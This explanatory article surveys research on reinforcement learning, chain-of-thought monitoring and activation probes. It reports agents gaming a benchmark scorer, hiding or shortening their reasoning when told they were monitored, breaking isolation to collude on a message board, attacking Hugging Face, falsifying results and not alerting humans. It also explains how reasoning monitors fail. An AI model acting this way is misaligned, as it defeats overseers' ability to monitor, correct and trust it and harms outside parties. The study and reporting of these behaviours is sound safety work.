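Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, A. Suppose the model answers a question eight times and gets it right twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each token in the right answers has an advantage of 0.75 and each token in the wrong ones has −0.25. In a right answer of 2,000 tokens, the step that solved the problem gets the same 0.75 as a mistake the model later corrected.

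Averaging over the group partly solves this problem. A phrase that appears once in each of the eight answers gets a total of 2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0. A phrase that appears once in both right answers and in two of the wrong ones gets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, whether it helped or just tended to appear alongside something that did. Blunders in a won chess game pose the same problem, but it is harder for an agent that works for hours before its only reward, because far more steps share that reward.

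In one example from Du and colleagues, the original model correctly works out that the answer is 7 but leaves out the tags, so its reward is 0. After reinforcement learning, the model does essentially the same arithmetic and adds the tags. The reward of 1 reinforces the arithmetic too, although only the tags raised the reward. Someone who saw only the rising scores could easily conclude that the model had become much better at arithmetic.

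### What training changed inside a small model

To separate the two effects, Du and colleagues scored each answer with and without the requirement for tags. They also looked for changes in the network's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a second, simpler network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a long list. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them respond to one recognisable thing.

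Researchers normally train a separate autoencoder for each network, which makes the lists impossible to compare. Du and colleagues trained a single one on activations from 13 saved versions of the model, from before training to the end, so each feature meant the same direction throughout. They could then measure its drift:

drift = average activation after training − average activation before

Most of the change was in about ten of the 12,288 features, and it was largest near the network's output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic signs, the marks around formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps. Those that grew weaker responded to the people, objects and units in the problem, and to connecting phrases.

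Du and colleagues tested whether these features mattered by adding the strengthened ones to the original model's activations, without any reinforcement learning. The table gives the percentage of answers in each category.

| Model | Right and in tags | Right, ignoring tags | Tags present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.0 | 27.5 | 9.2 |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5 | 30.8 | 53.3 |
| Original with features added | 19.2 | 33.3 | 60.0 |

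Adding the features reproduced the effect of the training, but adding random directions did not. Doubling the amount added ruined the model's answers. The margins of error are wide, so the third row isn't reliably better than the second, but both rows show a large gain in the use of tags and at most a small gain in mathematics.

After 2,000 more training steps, the mathematics did improve, with the share of correct answers, ignoring tags, rising from 30.0% to 40.8%. But some of the apparently new ability may have existed before training. In another model, Du and colleagues found 29 problems that the trained version got right but the original got wrong when it always chose the most likely token. When they sampled 64 answers at random to each problem from the original model, it solved all 29 at least once.

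They also found a set of features that the model's arithmetic depends on. Removing these features from the trained model lowered its accuracy on one set of problems from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed almost nothing. But adding the arithmetic features to an original model raised its accuracy by at most 6 points, while reinforcement learning raised it by about 34. The arithmetic features stay active as the trained model writes, but fade in the original.

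These models have between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and the experiments on cause and effect worked clearly only in the smallest. The results are good evidence that a rising reward can mostly reflect a change of format, but much weaker evidence about the large models that companies train on tasks lasting hours.

### Habits that carry over and habits that don't

Du and colleagues also tested whether a model would keep using the tags on other problems. A model trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, used them in 86% of its answers there and in 36% of its answers on MATH-500, a harder set that it hadn't trained on. This was enough to raise its MATH-500 score under the strict rule by 13 points, but its share of right answers, ignoring tags, rose by only 3 points, so most of what carried over was the format.

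A second habit did not carry over to problems outside training. During one long training run, the average answer shrank from 205 tokens to 9 because the model stopped showing its work and gave only the number in tags. The reward stayed high and still required the right number, so the model had probably memorised answers to its training problems. On GSM8K and MATH-500, which were not part of this run's training, the same model wrote solutions of normal length.

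Both habits earned reward in training, so the reward alone doesn't explain why only one of them spread. Perhaps the tags spread because they work for any problem, while a bare answer works only if the model has already learned the answer. Someone who watched the model only on the training problems would have thought it had lost the ability to reason in writing.

### Reasoning that is also an input

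Unlike the game agents in the earlier examples, many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or call a tool. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a unique opportunity for safety, because people can check the text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The paper also warns that the opportunity may be fragile and that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed.

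The written reasoning can affect what the model writes later because it becomes part of the text that determines the next token. Suppose a model writes that 17 × 6 is 102 and later adds 8 to get 110. A researcher can change the 102 to 112 and let the model continue. If the total becomes 120, the model used the written number, but if it stays at 110, the model got the total some other way.

A chain of thought can be accurate but incomplete, because the network does a great deal of computation for each token and outputs only that token. When a model writes "I'll check the second file", that sentence makes it more likely to open the file, but its reason for choosing that file may never appear in the text.

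### Testing the reasoning against a known cause

In April 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic tested this by adding hints to test questions and looking at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine Exame, describes this experiment and several later ones.

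In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hints. A reader would come away with a wrong explanation, which is worse than an incomplete one. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

Requiring an explanation to mention the hint may also be too strict a test. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. A person who glances at an answer key and then works toward the answer might write steps that do lead to it. Those steps would explain how the answer follows, but not why the person went in that direction.

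Reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. The UK's AI Security Institute had one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, check simulated runs in which another, GPT-6 Astra, had broken the rules. According to Exame, the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI doesn't report in its documentation how many runs this covers or why the monitor did worse. One possibility is that the reasoning made the violations sound justified. The institute also warns that models from the same family may miss the same problems. In other experiments in 2026, the reasoning helped monitors in some situations catch problems that the actions alone didn't reveal, so a developer would have to test each monitor with and without the reasoning.

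### What developers now say about relying on it

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* gave a reason for confidence in what models write while reasoning. If a model can't control that text, it can't easily hide anything in it. OpenAI measured this control by telling models to change their reasoning in some way and checking whether they did.

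Later results from OpenAI's tests, reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, undermined this reassurance. The tests used more than 13,000 tasks. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, in 60.9%. When testers told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less of it. Some of its successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no written reasoning.

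OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, mostly in tests that instructed it to. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text. OpenAI still monitors the reasoning and wants to keep it useful, but says developers also need ways to check a model besides reading its chain of thought.

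The same document reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra may well have behaved better, but if the flags depended partly on what the models wrote, some of the difference could come from Astra writing less that would reveal misbehaviour.

OpenAI expects the trend to continue. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make monitoring harder. The first is solving problems without writing anything down, which improves with better text prediction and some changes to the network's design. The second is controlling the reasoning, which can increase with reinforcement learning and training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect. The Russian business outlet Инк reports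 that, in separate tests, models with more control were no better at evading monitors.

Astra uses one such design, the looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token, much as the Sokoban agent updated its memory three times before each move. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models do most of their reasoning where nobody can read it.

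Training might also make reasoning easier to monitor. In December, Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, described a reward for reasoning that helps a reader predict the model's output. It improved monitoring in all three models that the team had deliberately made harder to monitor. This is promising, but text such as "I will now delete the file" can predict an action without giving the reason for it.

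### Why did OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then let three outside researchers study the agents' records at its offices for six days. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings, including why the agents seem to have attacked the company.

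The benchmark, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a test program through a specific weakness. This is impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs, though the designers didn't intend it to be. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to get a passing score anyway. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but many found a way to communicate and set up a shared message board.

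The record is enormous:

- About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- They posted more than 70,000 messages and files.
- The researchers received about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs, complete with reasoning. Many ran to millions of tokens.

A person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 35 eight-hour days to read one transcript of 5 million tokens. The researchers therefore had other AI agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, do most of the reading. These agents searched the transcripts, sorted messages into categories and picked out passages for people to check. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided. The researchers also traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, so they could compare what an agent wrote with what it did next.

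### Two motives that often came together

The researchers considered two main explanations. The agents may have been looking for solutions to their tasks, or trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. An analysis agent examined the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and recorded every reason they gave.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
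|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared equipment or login details | 66 |
| Exploring because an opportunity came up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Getting their test program reset | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The analysis agent then chose a main motive for each, naming the scorer in around 60% of cases and solutions or other agents' records in roughly 30%. METR concludes that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

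The results in the table depend heavily on that second step. Since 97 agents gave one reason and 89 gave the other, at least 86 gave both. METR says the two motives were often hard to separate, because an agent might want another agent's records either to copy a solution or to learn how the scorer had treated it. The researchers also had no time to check the classifications carefully.

The agents' earlier behaviour supports the conclusion better than the percentages do. For more than a day before the attack, most activity on the board was about ways to fool the scorer. Many agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, so they had little reason to look for genuine solutions.

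The written reasoning also explained why the agents kept looking for ways to cheat even after they had worked out the string that the scorer would accept as proof of success. They had read that the scorer would check how they got the string. OpenAI had never set up that check, so an observer who knew only the real rules wouldn't have guessed what the agents were trying to get around.

A better test of the motive would be to tell new agents exactly how the scorer works, or give them only tasks they could solve, and see whether they still joined an attack. METR couldn't do this because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated. The UK's AI Security Institute did run a test of this kind on Astra, according to Financial Express. In simulations, Astra often recognised the limits of its task in its reasoning and then went beyond them. It did so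 much less often when the instructions prohibited anything not listed.

### Helping the group

Some agents took part in experiments that could make them fail their own tasks but would give other agents information. METR describes their reasoning as reflecting substantial altruism toward their peers. Their participation would be stronger evidence of altruism if they had given up a good chance of success, but several had written that they had little left to lose because they expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one of these experiments dropped its own version when it judged the risk to its task too high.

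The agents may also have cooperated out of a habit from training. One researcher pointed out that they had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. Several people at OpenAI told METR that these models had tended to set up improvised message boards since at least May. This fits the idea that a habit carried over to a setting where nobody wanted it, but METR didn't investigate how training produced the habit.

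Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back in some way, but most carried on. One explained, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did. These statements show that the agents had the relevant information. It is still unclear whether the stated excuse caused the decision, which is the same question researchers studied in the hint experiments.

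### How far to trust the record and its readers

In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, the agents falsified actions or results. The cases METR found were small and obvious tests, and METR can't rule out subtler ones. The agents wrote that they were trying to fool the scorer, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people.

The agents did not appear to try to falsify their reasoning. METR suggests that they may have learned in training that scorers ignore it, since OpenAI tries not to reward or punish what a model writes in its reasoning. They may also have learned this from the paper that describes the benchmark. The reasoning in these transcripts may therefore be more trustworthy than some of the recorded actions, although an investigator would normally expect the opposite.

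The AI agents that read the transcripts were another weak point. They made mistakes that the researchers took some time to notice, such as leaving out a large amount of data. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. For example, one agent had described a malicious code change in harmless-sounding terms, and the analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. About 5% of the agents in the incident ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the analysis. METR found no case of the model lying but isn't confident that METR would have noticed one.

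OpenAI also chose the material and could remove confidential details from the report, although METR says the report discloses any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR is less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. Several kinds of evidence support the broad account of agents trying to beat a scorer, but much less evidence supports the split between 60% and 30%.

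### Errors that show before the agent writes them

Activation monitoring, one of the alternatives OpenAI is investigating, looks for warning signs inside the network instead of in the text. Aghzal and colleagues tried this on a common mistake by web agents, trying to use something that isn't on the page. In one example, an agent that has to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's website tries to type into a search box that isn't among the available actions, when it should click "Shop".

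Researchers ran a model with 7 billion parameters on live websites. At each step the agent received a list of possible actions and had to choose one, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions weren't on the list. It often invented actions called "Search", "Explore" or "Find", which suggests that it was following a reasonable plan for a different website.

A simple probe could often predict the mistake before the agent had written any of its answer. Its risk score was higher for a step that would go wrong than for one that wouldn't in 80% of comparisons. Aghzal and colleagues then used a similar probe, which reads the agent's activations just as it starts to name its target, to push those activations toward a valid choice. This corrected up to 85% of the mistakes but made 7% of the valid actions invalid. At those rates, the share of invalid actions would fall from about 33% to about 10%.

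They were much less successful at explaining why the mistakes happen. Changing selected parts of the network corrected at most 8.9% of them, so the cause seems to be spread over many parts. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text revealed no features that explained the errors.

Aghzal and colleagues also had difficulty finding out which part of the input an action depended on. When they scrambled the network's representation of the action list, the agent still made about half of its valid choices, because it had used the same item earlier and could copy it from its history. In another test, they took the agent's chosen action off the list. The agent then invented an action in only 38% of cases, and after one step the new run was too different from the old one to compare.

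When the researchers presented the same actions as a numbered list instead of in JSON, a data format, the probe's predictions became much worse and the correction lost much of its effect. An engineer could still use the probe as an alarm for one agent, but would have to test it again after any change to how the agent receives its list of actions.
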